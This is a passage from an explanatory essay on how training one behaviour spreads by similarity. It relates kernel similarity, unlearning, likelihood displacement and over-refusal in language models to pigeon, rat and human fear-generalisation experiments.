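Kernel similarity is the size of K, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lu and colleagues divide this by the value for x_o paired with itself, so every request has a similarity of 1 to itself.

In Ren and Sutherland's demonstration with handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as "4" but hardly affected its prediction for a 0. Over-refusal follows the same pattern, in that training a model to refuse one kind of request also makes it more likely to refuse similar requests.

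The size of K doesn't show the direction of the effect. When Ren and Sutherland trained language models on ordinary English replies, a related measure showed a strong influence on strings of random words, but the influence made those strings less probable. The direction can also change during training. Rephrasings that the model never saw in training at first became more probable along with the trained reply. Later they became less probable, because G had shrunk and the trained reply was taking up more of the total probability.

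*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that one-step influence is also symmetric. If a step towards refusing A raises the log probability of refusing B by some amount, the corresponding step on B raises the log probability of refusing A by the same amount. An asymmetry of the kind Tversky described would need another source, such as different starting points. For example, increasing a refusal probability by a tenth takes it from 1% to 1.1%, but from 40% to 44%. Repeated training can also create an asymmetry if one topic takes more steps to learn.

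### Gradient ascent on one deleted example

Dolgova and Stich work out the accumulated effect of many steps in linear regression, where the model predicts a number x·θ and the loss is the squared error. Let f be the representation of the deleted example, q that of another example, and r_f and r_q the model's errors on them. Each step of gradient ascent makes the error on f worse:

θ_new = θ + 2η r_f f

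Taking the inner product of both sides with f, and then with q, shows what happens to the two errors:

r_f,new = (1 + 2η|f|²) r_f

r_q,new = r_q + 2η(q·f) r_f

The error on the deleted example grows by a fixed factor at each step, like compound interest. The other example picks up a share of that error in proportion to its inner product with f. Adding up T steps gives

r_q(T) = r_q(0) + (q·f) M r_f(0), where M = [(1 + 2η|f|²)^T − 1] / |f|²

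Squaring this produces the starting loss, a term containing r_q(0) × r_f(0), and a term containing (q·f)². If the errors come from independent noise with variance σ², the starting errors on two examples in a large data set are almost uncorrelated, so the middle term averages to nearly zero. Retraining without f would change the loss on q by even less. The expected excess loss relative to retraining is therefore approximately

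(q·f)² M² σ²

Suppose all representations have length 1, η is 0.05 and training runs for 10 steps. M is then 1.59, and the excess loss is 2.06σ² at a cosine of 0.9, 0.64σ² at 0.5 and 0.03σ² at 0.1. These losses are in the ratio 81 : 25 : 1. Training for 20 steps instead multiplies all three by about 13, so in this model more training increases the total damage without changing its relative distribution, which depends on similarity.

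The result holds on average but may not hold for a single example. If the error on q starts at 1 and the update shifts it by −0.5, the loss on q falls from 1 to 0.25. A close neighbour of the deleted example can therefore improve, so a forecast is more reliable for a group of neighbours than for a single question.

### Signed changes, squared losses and Shepard's curve

The error on q shifts in proportion to the inner product, whereas the loss depends on its square. For the same three cosines, the shifts are in the ratio 9:5:1. At a cosine of −0.9 the loss is the same as at 0.9, but the shift has the opposite sign. The sign matters in refusal training, where every harmful example pushes towards refusal, so in a linear model a request with a negative cosine to the target should become less likely to be refused.

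Comparing these curves with Shepard's exponential requires converting cosines into distances. The straight-line distance between two arrows of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos), which is 0.45, 1 and 1.34 for the three cosines. The table uses a sensitivity of 1.39 so that the exponential equals the squared loss at a cosine of 0.5. All values are percentages of the effect at a cosine of 1.

| Cosine with the trained case | Signed change | Squared loss | Shepard's exponential |
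|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Shepard's exponential curve predicts less damage than the linear results close to the target and more far from it. The comparison is loose because Shepard's distances are psychological and his curve gives a probability of generalising, not a loss. Even so, the linear results give a more specific prediction for distant cases, which is no effect at right angles to the target.

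Both linear curves also have a rounded top, which was the condition for peak shift in Spence's theory. If the target is at 0 degrees and a permitted contrast example with half the target's strength is at 60 degrees, the net push towards refusal is 0.75 at the target but reaches its maximum of 0.87 at −30 degrees, on the side away from the contrast example.

Refusal rates need not follow any of these curves, because the model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose three harmless requests start with a refusal score of −4, which is a probability of about 2%, and training adds 6 times each request's cosine similarity with the target. The probability of refusal becomes 80% at a cosine of 0.9, 27% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.1. A model that always gives its most probable reply would refuse only the closest of the three. A sharp boundary in refusals can therefore occur even when the change in scores is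 linear in similarity, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has learned a rule.

### Random labels and the span of the deleted examples

Some unlearning methods give each deleted example a new random label at every step instead of reversing its training. Dolgova and Stich analyse this for a two-label classifier that has at least as many features as examples and can fit every example exactly. Each update adds a weighted sum of the deleted examples' representations to the weights. Training also applies weight decay, which shrinks all the weights. Apart from that shrinking, the weights can change only within the span of the deleted examples' representations, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them.

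Any other example splits into a part inside the span, called its projection, and a part at right angles to it. Only the projection transmits damage. If the projection of q is α₁f₁ + α₂f₂, then

change in score of q = α₁ × (change in score of f₁) + α₂ × (change in score of f₂)

The damage to a retained example can differ from a prototype forecast, which uses the average of the forget set. Suppose the deleted examples are f₁ = (1, 0, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1, 0), with scores of +4 and −4 because they have opposite labels. Training on random labels pulls both scores towards 0. A retained example at (0.6, −0.6, 0.53) has a cosine of 0 with the average of f₁ and f₂, so the prototype forecast predicts no damage. But its projection onto the span of the deleted examples is 0.6f₁ − 0.6f₂, so its score falls by 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 when both of their scores reach 0.

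Unlike an exemplar model's summed similarity, the projection does not grow when an example is repeated, although repetition can speed up training. An unusual example adds a new direction to the span, so the breadth of the forget set matters more than its size. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 10 deleted examples in unrelated directions capture on average 1% of the squared length of a randomly chosen vector, and 500 capture half. Damage from a very diverse forget set should therefore reach almost everything.

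Damage also stops being local if training goes on too long. With weight decay, all scores eventually drift to 0, so the model ends up guessing on every example, even those very different from the deleted ones.

### Why training on the retain set leaves damage nearby

The obvious remedy is to train on the retained examples at the same time. Dolgova and Stich prove that if this training covers the whole retain set and runs to convergence with very weak weight decay, the model's expected scores on the retained examples match those of a retrained model. The two models' scores can still differ on new examples close to the deleted ones.

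A case with two features shows why. A retained example r = (1, 0) has a score of 5, and the deleted example is f = (0.6, 0.8). Retraining without f gives the weights (5, 0), the smallest that fit r, and these give f a score of 3. Unlearning has to keep r's score at 5 while training f on random labels, which average out to an even chance and so pull its score to 0. The weights that do both are (5, −3.75).

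Suppose the correct label for a new example at (0.8, 0.6) is positive. The retrained model gives the example a score of 4, or a 98% probability of the correct label. The unlearned model gives it 1.75, or 85%. Both models give the same score on r, so a test on the retain set would reveal no damage. Training on r fixes the weights only in the direction of r, while the false target for f determines them in the remaining direction.

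The choice of target causes this error, which then spreads through overlap with f. If the target score on f had been 3, the unlearned model would have matched the retrained one everywhere. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on the retained neighbours of the deleted examples. They test this method on image classifiers.

Contrast examples in refusal training probably have the same limitation as a retain set, because they correct the model's responses only to requests that overlap with those examples.

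### Likelihood displacement

Similarity between replies can also cause a prohibition to make the forbidden behaviour more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and widens the gap in log probability between the preferred reply and the rejected one. The gap can widen even while both replies become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's probability.

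In one of their experiments, a small model called OLMo-1B learned from a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In the simplest case, the log probability of any word z changes in proportion to

z · (preferred − rejected)

plus an amount that is the same for every word. Each word here stands for the vector that the model uses to score it. Suppose the vectors are (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, 0) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), which gives −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the training requires, but "Yes" gains more than either. The negative meaning that the two trained words share has cancelled out.

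For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden representations. If H⁺ is the sum of the representations at each step of the preferred reply, and H⁻ the same for the rejected one, then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score should mean more displacement. The researchers ranked the pairs in a preference data set by this score and trained models on five groups of 512 pairs, each from a different point in the ranking. The higher the group's score, the further the preferred replies fell in probability. Neither counting the edits needed to turn one reply into the other nor comparing only the last hidden representations identified the harmful pairs. A forecast can therefore fail even when it uses the right network's representations, if it summarises them in the wrong way.

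Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of replies to unsafe prompts, then trained each model on its own pairs to prefer refusals over compliance. In more than 70% of pairs, both replies were refusals. The training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop.

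In the first of these tests, the ranking may partly reflect length. Pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected reply, because a longer reply adds more terms to the sum. The filtering experiment used a version of the score that corrects for length, so it is stronger evidence for similarity.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a later study, led by Wenlong Deng, of a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. In that study, the harmful penalties often fell on correct steps within wrong answers. The researchers used a new influence score to identify those steps, and exempting them from the penalties stabilised training and improved the model's reasoning. This extends the mechanism to another training method but doesn't retest CHES.

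Penalising an unlikely reply also moves probability to whichever reply was already the most likely, regardless of similarity. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Suppose three unrelated replies have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and a training step penalises the last. The step raises the scores of the first two in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.80 and 0.15, and lowers the penalised score by 0.95. The new probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%, so the second reply loses 6 percentage points while the penalised one loses 4. Gradient ascent in unlearning applies the same kind of penalty, so it can suppress a good reply simply because another was more likely.

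### Where deep networks depart from the linear results

Dolgova and Stich's derivations keep the representations fixed, but training a deep network changes them, which also changes K. Ren and Sutherland tracked K for 200 digit images over 1,000 passes through the training data. K's size changed a great deal, but after an unstable early phase, the ranking of which digits most affected which stayed fairly stable. Computing K directly for a language model takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size instead, which was also relatively stable.

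*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that K changes in size during language model fine-tuning but largely keeps its directions. A change in size alone makes training faster or slower without altering which examples it affects most. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning behaves like learning with a fixed kernel if a penalty keeps the weights close to their original values. Lu and colleagues also found that kernel similarities stayed stable during refusal training.

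Other results show influence changing more during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows mathematically that, in networks made only of linear layers, one example's influence on another varies during training. In *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025), researchers removed individual training examples for one pass at a time and measured the effect on the loss. Most examples had a steady influence, but the influence of some rose late or fluctuated widely.

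These two results concern networks trained from scratch, so they are weaker evidence about refusal training, which usually only briefly adjusts a trained model. Even a stable ranking can only be used to predict which requests will be worst affected, not how many the model will refuse.

Cosine similarity is also only a substitute for kernel similarity. The two are closely related for the final layer's weights, because the overlap of the gradients there is the inner product of the hidden representations. Earlier layers also contribute to kernel similarity. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with the later layers frozen, kernel similarity can't exceed a weighted inner product of the hidden representations by more than a small remainder. Spread must therefore be small when weighted similarity is low, but it can be small even when weighted similarity is high. The weighting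 may also favour some directions, whereas ordinary cosine similarity treats all directions equally.

Finally, the representations of unrelated requests may not be at right angles in practice. When Razin and colleagues compared hidden representations from different replies in Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products were positive. If unrelated requests have a typical cosine of 0.5 with the target, the squared-loss rule predicts 31% as much damage to them as to requests at 0.9. An experimenter could mistake this damage for a general impairment, although it would come from a component that all the representations share.

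## Experiments on animals

Pigeons see colour well and will peck a lighted disc thousands of times for occasional grain, so experimenters can change the disc's colour and measure a generalisation gradient from the rate of pecking. Guttman and Kalish (1956), in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization*, trained four groups of pigeons, each on a single wavelength: 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres (nm), a range that people see as green to orange. Food followed a peck about once a minute, at unpredictable times. Birds trained this way keep pecking long after the food stops, so the experimenters could then show 11 wavelengths in random order, 12 times each, without giving any food.

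Each group of pigeons pecked most at its own training colour and less at colours on either side. Pecking fell to a small fraction of its peak about 30 nm away. Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958) describes the decline as proportional to the difference in wavelength. That would be a straight line rather than Shepard's exponential, but his law concerns psychological distance, and equal steps in wavelength may not look equal to a pigeon.

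Guttman and Kalish also tested whether pigeons generalise between colours because they fail to tell them apart. Earlier work had measured how small a change in wavelength a pigeon can detect in different parts of the spectrum. If the idea was right, generalisation gradients should have been narrow where the birds detect small changes and wide where they don't. Contrary to this prediction, the four gradients had much the same width. Later measurements of pigeon colour vision disagreed with the older ones, so the fault may have been in the measure of similarity and not in the idea.

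Other animals seem to generalise much as pigeons do. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to birds and concluded that patterns of generalisation are largely the same across these groups.

### Flat gradients

Jenkins and Harrison (1960) showed that a gradient can also be almost absent. They rewarded pigeons for pecking while a tone of 1,000 hertz (Hz) sounded. Birds that heard the tone throughout training later pecked at nearly the same rate whatever tone they heard, and kept pecking in silence. Other birds had periods of silence during training in which pecking brought no food. *Searching for nothing* (Pinto and Salgado, 2023) reports that these birds pecked fast at tones close to 1,000 Hz and more slowly the further a tone was from it.

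Silence has no frequency, so the training made the tone worth attending to but gave the second group no information about which tones to ignore. In Nosofsky's model, a tone that is always on predicts nothing and gets little attention weight, so differences in frequency add almost nothing to the distance between cases. Guttman and Kalish's pigeons produced steep gradients without an unrewarded colour, possibly because a pigeon looks at the disc it is pecking but can ignore a sound from elsewhere in the box.

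Two learners can be equally able to tell tones apart and have heard the same tone paired with the same reward, yet one generalises to all tones and the other only to similar ones. This difference matters for any forecast based on similarity.

### Peak shift in pigeons and bees

Hanson (1959), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550 nm light. Each of four groups also saw a second colour that never brought food, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, and a control group saw no second colour. In the test, the control birds pecked most at 550 nm. Birds whose unrewarded colour was close to 550 nm pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour they had not seen in training. The shift was smaller in the group whose unrewarded colour was 590 nm.

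Spence's theory predicts the direction of this shift but not the height of the peak. Hanson's discrimination groups pecked considerably faster at their new peak than the control birds did at 550 nm, which subtraction alone can't explain. If refusal behaved the same way, adding permitted contrast examples could make a model refuse some requests more often.

The displacement is modest. Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with a rewarded colour at 550 nm and an unrewarded one at 574 nm. The birds tested with colours around the rewarded one pecked most at 538 and 544 nm. Bumblebees in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) showed a weaker shift, responding about equally to the rewarded colour and to its neighbour on the side away from the unrewarded one.

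Peak shift may also be temporary. Terrace (1965) found it in pigeons after 15 sessions of discrimination training. After 60 sessions the shift had disappeared, although the gradient was still lopsided.

Blough (1975) found another irregularity with long training. Pigeons pecked more at colours just either side of the unrewarded colour than at colours further away, and these "shoulders" persisted through months of training. A damage curve with shoulders would drop steeply next to the target, go below its distant level, and then rise again. The simple similarity hypothesis predicts a smooth fall with distance instead, and a forecast that fits well early in training could later get the order of near and distant cases wrong.

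### Punishing one colour out of seven

The experiments above all withheld food to stop a response. Honig and Slivka (1964), in *Stimulus Generalization of the Effects of Punishment*, used shock instead, which makes their experiment the closest animal parallel to a prohibition. They rewarded three pigeons with food for pecking at seven wavelengths of light from 490 to 610 nm, presented in random order, until each bird pecked at about the same rate for all of them. They then added a brief shock for pecking at the middle wavelength, 550 nm, while still rewarding pecks at all seven.

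Honig and Slivka used shocks to punish pecking at 550 nm, so any drop in pecking at the other six wavelengths was a side effect. At first the drop spread widely, but as testing went on it became increasingly concentrated around the punished wavelength. When Honig and Slivka stopped the shocks, pecking recovered at all seven wavelengths, and two of the three birds went back to responding equally to all of them.

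Because the birds started from equal rates, the experiment has a much better baseline than most tests of chatbots, but it doesn't show how much of the early, broad drop came from similarity. Suppose a bird pecks 60 times a minute at every colour before the shocks. Afterwards it pecks 10 times a minute at 550 nm, 20 times at 530 and 570, and 35 times at 490 and 610 (invented numbers). Even the most distant colours lose 25 pecks a minute, which could come from general fear of the box or from a very wide gradient. Only the additional loss of 25 at the target and 15 at its nearest neighbours clearly depends on colour. Separating the effect of general fear from that of similarity would take a control condition like the one in the mouse experiment described earlier.

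Honig and Slivka attribute the final gradient to two processes together: the effect of punishment generalised, and the birds learned to tell the punished colour from the safe ones. A linear model with a single neighbour shows how these could produce the narrowing. Let the cosine similarity between the neighbour and the target be c, and suppose that punishment lowers the tendency to peck at the target by 10 units. The neighbour then falls by 10c. Food for pecking at the neighbour brings it back to normal, which also raises the target by 10c². The next shocks push the target back down by 10c², and the neighbour falls by 10c³. After n rounds of this,

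loss at the neighbour = 10 × c^(2n + 1)

| Rounds of correction | Neighbour with cosine 0.8 | Neighbour with cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | under 0.1 |

Responding recovers almost at once for distant colours and takes much longer for close ones, so the gradient steepens. In this model, similarity predicts both how far responding to a harmless case falls and how many corrections it needs afterwards.

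The comparison with language models is limited because the birds kept earning food throughout the experiment. Each rewarded peck at 530 or 570 nm gave them another contrast example. A developer usually stops training a model before testing it, so the model can't recover in this way during the test. The broad early gradient is therefore the better guide to a prohibition trained without nearby contrast examples, and the later gradient is the better guide to one trained with many. The recovery after the shocks ended also depended on the birds returning to the punished colour and finding it safe.

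Each of the three birds served as its own comparison, so the experiment shows that punishment can produce a gradient. Three birds are too few to estimate how wide the gradient usually is, or how often a lasting imbalance remains after punishment, as it did in one bird.

### Punishment without a safe alternative

Honig then tested whether the gradient depends on the chance to learn what is safe (*The Role of Discrimination Training in the Generalization of Punishment*, 1966). Pigeons learned to peck equally at three parallel lines shown at various angles. He then punished all the birds for pecking at vertical lines. One group also had periods with no lines on the disc, when pecking brought no shock. Two other groups had no chance to learn this difference.

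During recovery from punishment, the group with the safe periods pecked least at vertical lines and more at other angles. The other two groups had flat gradients, so the drop in their pecking did not depend on how similar an angle was to the punished one, even though all the groups had experience with the various angles before punishment began.

The safe condition was a blank disc, from which the birds learned that shock went with the lines. The disc has no angle, so, as in Jenkins and Harrison's experiment, the safe condition could not have taught them where the boundary lay between vertical and tilted lines. After this training, the angle nevertheless began to affect their responding. Honig concludes that animals need a discrimination of this kind before a punished stimulus can control the reduction in responding.

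Honig's result narrows the similarity hypothesis considerably, because distance between cases predicted the side effects of punishment only in birds that also had unpunished cases to compare with the target. Typical refusal training meets this condition, since it mixes harmful requests with thousands of ordinary ones. An unlearning method that trains only on the forget set does not meet it, and the result suggests that the damage from such a method could be much less selective.

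These experiments show both ways that contrast examples could work in the exemplar model. Honig's blank disc made the line's angle matter but could not remove the loss at slightly tilted lines. The neighbouring colours in Honig and Slivka's experiment could correct particular errors.

### Suppression by a warning tone

Shock can also stop behaviour that doesn't cause it. In conditioned suppression, an animal works for food and occasionally hears a tone that ends in a shock it can't avoid. The animal soon stops working during the tone. This is learned fear of the tone rather than punishment for working, because the shock comes whatever the animal does.

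Such fear also spreads by similarity. Goldberg (1961) describes an experiment by Ray and Stein in which a tone of 1,800 cycles per second ended in shock and a tone of 200 never did. The animals stopped pressing the bar only during the higher tone. When they heard tones between the two, they pressed less as the tones became more similar to the one that ended in shock. Hoffman and Fleshler measured a gradient of this kind in pigeons in 1961.

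In *Stimulus Aspects of Aversive Controls*, Hoffman and Fleshler (1964) then looked for peak shift. They gave one group of pigeons a tone that ended in shock, and another group the same tone plus a second one that never did. The first group's suppression gradient was symmetrical, while the second group's was lopsided but still peaked at the shock tone. Contrast training had therefore changed how the side effects were distributed without moving the peak. A developer who looked only for a displaced peak of refusal would miss this kind of asymmetry.

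During testing, when suppression was fading at all tones, the slope of the gradient increased markedly in both groups. This suggests another explanation for part of the narrowing in Honig and Slivka's experiment. If fear fades everywhere, the weak fear at distant tones will be the first to become too small to affect pecking, so the gradient can narrow without the animal learning anything specific about the neighbours. In the linear model above, by contrast, rewards at the neighbours cause the narrowing. One could distinguish the two explanations by leaving some neighbouring colours out of the punishment phase and testing them only at the end.

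In a second experiment, Hoffman and Fleshler gave the discrimination group shocks that did not depend on the tones. The faded gradient came back, with the same asymmetry, so the birds had retained the pattern even though their behaviour no longer showed it. A single test that finds no collateral damage can therefore mislead, because behaviour that seems to have recovered in harmless cases may be suppressed again when something raises the general level of caution.

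### Adding measured gradients together

A shift in the right direction is only weak evidence for Spence's theory, because other theories predict it too. A stronger test is to measure the two gradients separately and add them to predict the result of contrast training in other animals. Klein (1973), in *Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation*, did this with 12 pigeons in a box with a foot treadle. A shock came every 5 seconds unless the bird pressed the treadle, and each press postponed the next shock by 20 seconds. The trained response was a precaution, so it somewhat resembles refusal.

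Klein divided the birds into three groups of four, each with a danger signal, during which shocks were due, and a safety signal, during which there were none:

- In the first group, 1,000 Hz meant danger and white noise meant safety. Pressing was highest at 1,000 Hz and fell off evenly on both sides.
- In the second, white noise meant danger and 1,500 Hz meant safety. Pressing was lowest at 1,500 Hz and rose on both sides.
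- In the third, 1,000 Hz meant danger and 1,500 Hz meant safety.

According to Spence, adding the first two gradients should give the third. The predicted gradient had the right general shape, and four of its seven points matched the third group's results almost exactly. It predicted that 54% of responses would fall on the side of 1,000 Hz away from the safe tone, but 58% did. Since a symmetrical gradient would give 50%, the theory predicted only half of the observed displacement. The group still responded most at 1,000 Hz, and only one bird showed a clear peak shift, in one of its tests.

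The shortfall is weaker evidence against Spence than it looks. Individual birds' figures in these tests ranged from 54% to 62%, so the forecast was at the edge of their range. The forecast also depended on Klein's arbitrary choice to set the highest point of the second group's gradient to zero when turning it into negative numbers. The summed curve then had a total of 82 units, about 44 of them (54%) on the side away from the safe tone. A lower zero point would subtract the same additional amount at every tone. If that removed 20 units from each side, 24 of the remaining 42 would lie on the far side, or 57%. The shape of the curve is therefore better evidence than the size of the shift.

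The experiment counts against Terrace's rival explanation, that peak shift is a movement away from a stimulus that has become unpleasant. The 1,500 Hz tone in Klein's box marked a time without shocks. Other experiments had shown that such periods are rewarding for animals, yet the gradient was still skewed away from the tone. Gradient addition needs only two opposite tendencies, so it doesn't require the stimulus to be unpleasant.

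Klein's results also bear on whether fear generalises differently from reward. The psychologist Neal Miller held that external cues control avoidance more tightly than approach, and runway tests with rats had produced steeper gradients for avoidance. Klein found gradients comparable with those from similar experiments with food and concluded that fear and reward do not differ in any basic way. When the first group faced no shocks during testing, 90% of its responses were to the 1,000 Hz tone, but when Klein scheduled avoidable shocks, the same birds responded to every tone. The shocks seemed to increase responding to every tone by a similar amount, so the apparent breadth of generalisation depended on how threatened the birds were.

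As expected, the birds found it harder to tell danger from safety when the two signals were more similar. Birds that had to distinguish a tone from a noise took an average of 10.7 sessions to reach Klein's standard, barely above the minimum of 10, while those that had to distinguish two tones took 29.

Adding excitatory and inhibitory curves works less well for ants. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* (2016) fitted a bell curve to the ants' responses after training with one odour, then looked for an inhibitory curve that, when added to the first, would explain their responses after training with a rewarded and an unrewarded odour. Even with the inhibitory curve chosen to fit the results, the sum of the two curves left large errors. Pigeons hearing pure tones may be close to the simple case Spence had in mind, whereas experience with two odours may change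 how similar they seem to an ant.

The evidence better supports Spence's prediction that unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel the peak shift. *When time matters* (2026) reports no peak shift in experiments that placed unrewarded stimuli symmetrically around the rewarded one.

### One-sided gradients for size

Size and loudness have an obvious zero, unlike colours and tones, and their gradients are often one-sided. Kosaki and Pearce (2015), in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, trained 24 rats to find a hidden platform in a square pool. Black panels marked the two walls next to platforms, and the other two were bare. The panels were 50 cm wide for half the rats and 100 cm wide for the rest. For the test, the experimenters removed the platforms and put a 50 cm panel opposite a 100 cm one.

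The rats trained with 50 cm panels spent more time by the new 100 cm panel than by the familiar one. Those trained with 100 cm panels spent almost equal time by the two, with 30.7% by the familiar panel and 28.1% by the new one. Two further experiments with other widths also found more generalisation from short to long than from long to short. A review that Kosaki and Pearce cite found a similar asymmetry in 67 experiments from Pavlov's laboratory that used lights, whistles and bells.

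Kosaki and Pearce explain this unequal spread with ordinary symmetric gradients, although it could also be taken as support for Tversky's claim that similarity itself is asymmetric. The bare walls never had a platform, so the rats learned to avoid them. Because a bare wall is in effect a panel of zero width, this avoidance spreads more to a short panel than to a long one and makes the short panel less attractive. This is Spence's theory, with the bare walls serving as an unplanned contrast case. However, it also implies that rats trained on the long panel should clearly prefer it, and in the first experiment their preference was too small to be statistically reliable.

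Testing too narrow a range of values can make a gradient look more one-sided than it is. In an experiment that rewarded pigeons for responding to one light intensity but not another, all 12 birds responded most to an intensity beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Six birds had only three test values beyond the rewarded intensity, and two of these birds kept responding more up to the last value. The other six had a wider range, and responding eventually fell in all of them.

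In choice tasks, animals can respond just as consistently to a signal well outside the trained range as to the trained signals. Pinto and Salgado describe pigeons that learned to peck one key after a 2-second signal and a second key after signals of 6 or 18 seconds. At 36 seconds, twice the longest trained duration, they chose the second key as consistently as at 18. A bird choosing between two keys needs only to judge which trained duration is closer, whereas a bird pecking at a single disc can slow down when the disc looks unfamiliar. Refusing or answering is more like choosing between two keys, so over-refusal may not decline as requests become less similar to the forbidden ones, as Guttman and Kalish's pecking rates did when the stimulus moved away from the trained one.

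### Similarity beyond one physical dimension

Nearly all of these experiments vary one physical quantity, so the experimenter can order the cases in advance. Requests to a language model differ in many ways at once. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* (2019) reports that orderly gradients also occur with stimuli that vary along several dimensions, once those dimensions have been converted to a single axis. This conversion is difficult because the experimenter has to fix the axis before seeing the responses.

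Similarity can be misleading even along a single dimension. After training with short and long signals, a pigeon that gets no signal should choose the "short" key, because zero is the shortest possible duration. In earlier experiments with a 2-second short signal, pigeons chose "short" on 92% to 97% of trials after that signal, but on only 62% to 73% of trials with no signal. If similarity is measured in seconds, generalisation by similarity appears to break down here.

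Pinto and Salgado suspected that the birds were reacting to the absence of a familiar event. They trained 12 pigeons to time an empty interval, a period of darkness between two markers, so that a zero-second trial would look more like the training trials while still being 2 seconds shorter than a 2-second trial. In one version of the task, the birds chose "short" on 85% of 2-second trials and 91% of zero-second trials. In the other, they chose it on 87% and 81%.

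## Experiments on people

Most experiments on human fear pair a harmless stimulus with a shock and then measure fear of related stimuli. The shock comes whatever the person does, as in conditioned suppression, so the results concern learned fear more than punishment. People group things by meaning as well as by appearance, so an experimenter can pair shocks with a picture of a cow and then test fear of a bat, another mammal. People can also report the rule they think they have learned.

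### A gradient of fear for movements

In *Generalization Gradients in Cued and Contextual Pain-Related Fear*, Meulders, Vandebroek and colleagues (2013) had 58 women move a joystick in set directions. For half of them, a painful shock followed 75% of movements to one side and none to the other. The other half received as many shocks, but between movements, so no movement predicted pain. All the women then made the two trained movements and six new ones that lay between them, without further shocks. The researchers measured fear by how strongly the women blinked at a burst of noise.

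In the first half of the test, the first group's blink response fell steadily from the painful movement to the safe one. The second group showed no such gradient. Both groups had received the same number of shocks, so general fear can't explain the difference. Honig and Slivka's pigeon experiment lacked this control.

The gradient disappeared in the second half of the test. Average reported fear of the painful movement fell from 62 points at the end of training to 32 after the first 32 test movements and 20 after the next 32. As with Honig and Slivka's pigeons, the early gradient is the better guide to how a language model would behave, because a model doesn't keep learning during a test.

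The result also depended on how fear was measured. The women rated the painful movement as more frightening than the rest, but they rated the new movements about as frightening as the safe one. Meulders and colleagues point out that the women gave these ratings only after each block of 32 movements, when fear had partly faded. The women had also practised all eight movements before any shocks, which may have weakened the gradient.

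How far a learned fear spreads also depends on the material. In *A parametric study of fear generalization to faces and non-face objects*, people rated the likelihood of shock for images that changed step by step from the one paired with shock. Ratings stayed above those for the most distant image for four steps with faces, but for only three with abstract blobs. Similarity therefore can't be compared across materials by counting steps.

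### Fear that follows categories

Fear can spread between things that are linked only because a person has learned to group them. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, used a matching task to teach people two categories of four abstract figures each. They then paired one figure with shock. People then expected shock after the other three figures in its category too, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose.

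The grouping was arbitrary, so the figures' visual similarity would not have predicted this spread. Similarity between the learner's representations of the figures might have, if learning to group them had made those representations more alike.

Learned safety generalised less than learned fear. When the experimenters repeatedly showed the figure previously paired with shock, now without shock, fear of the other members also fell. Showing one of the other members without shock did not reduce fear of the figure that had been paired with it. If refusal training worked the same way, permitted contrast examples could correct over-refusal without weakening refusal of the target. The linear model of Honig and Slivka's experiment, however, predicts some weakening.

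The variety of the examples affects how far fear spreads. In *We have nothing to fear but everything*, one group received shocks with bananas and another with various fruits, while vegetables were always safe. Fear spread further in the group trained on various fruits, even to vegetables. The Bayesian size principle predicts wider generalisation from more varied examples, but it can't explain why fear spread to vegetables, which were safe during training.

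### Typical and atypical examples

Some members of a category are more typical than others. A bear, for example, is a more typical mammal than an armadillo. Dunsmoor and Murphy (2014), in *Stimulus Typicality Determines How Broadly Fear Is Generalized*, tested whether typicality affects the spread of fear. They trained 19 people to fear typical members of an animal category and 18 to fear atypical members. The first group then saw new atypical animals from the same category, and the second saw new typical ones. Fear spread more readily from typical to atypical animals than the other way round.

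The two groups of animals shared the same number of features whichever came first, so similarity alone doesn't predict the difference. In an exemplar model, the summed similarity between three typical and three atypical animals is the same in both directions, because the model adds up the same nine pairs.

A prototype model can predict the opposite result. Suppose the typical animals lie at the centre of a map and the three atypical ones are evenly spaced around it at a distance of 2. The average of each training set is then at the centre. With c = 1, training on typical animals gives the atypical ones a similarity of exp(−2), or 0.14, while training on atypical animals gives the typical ones a similarity of 1.

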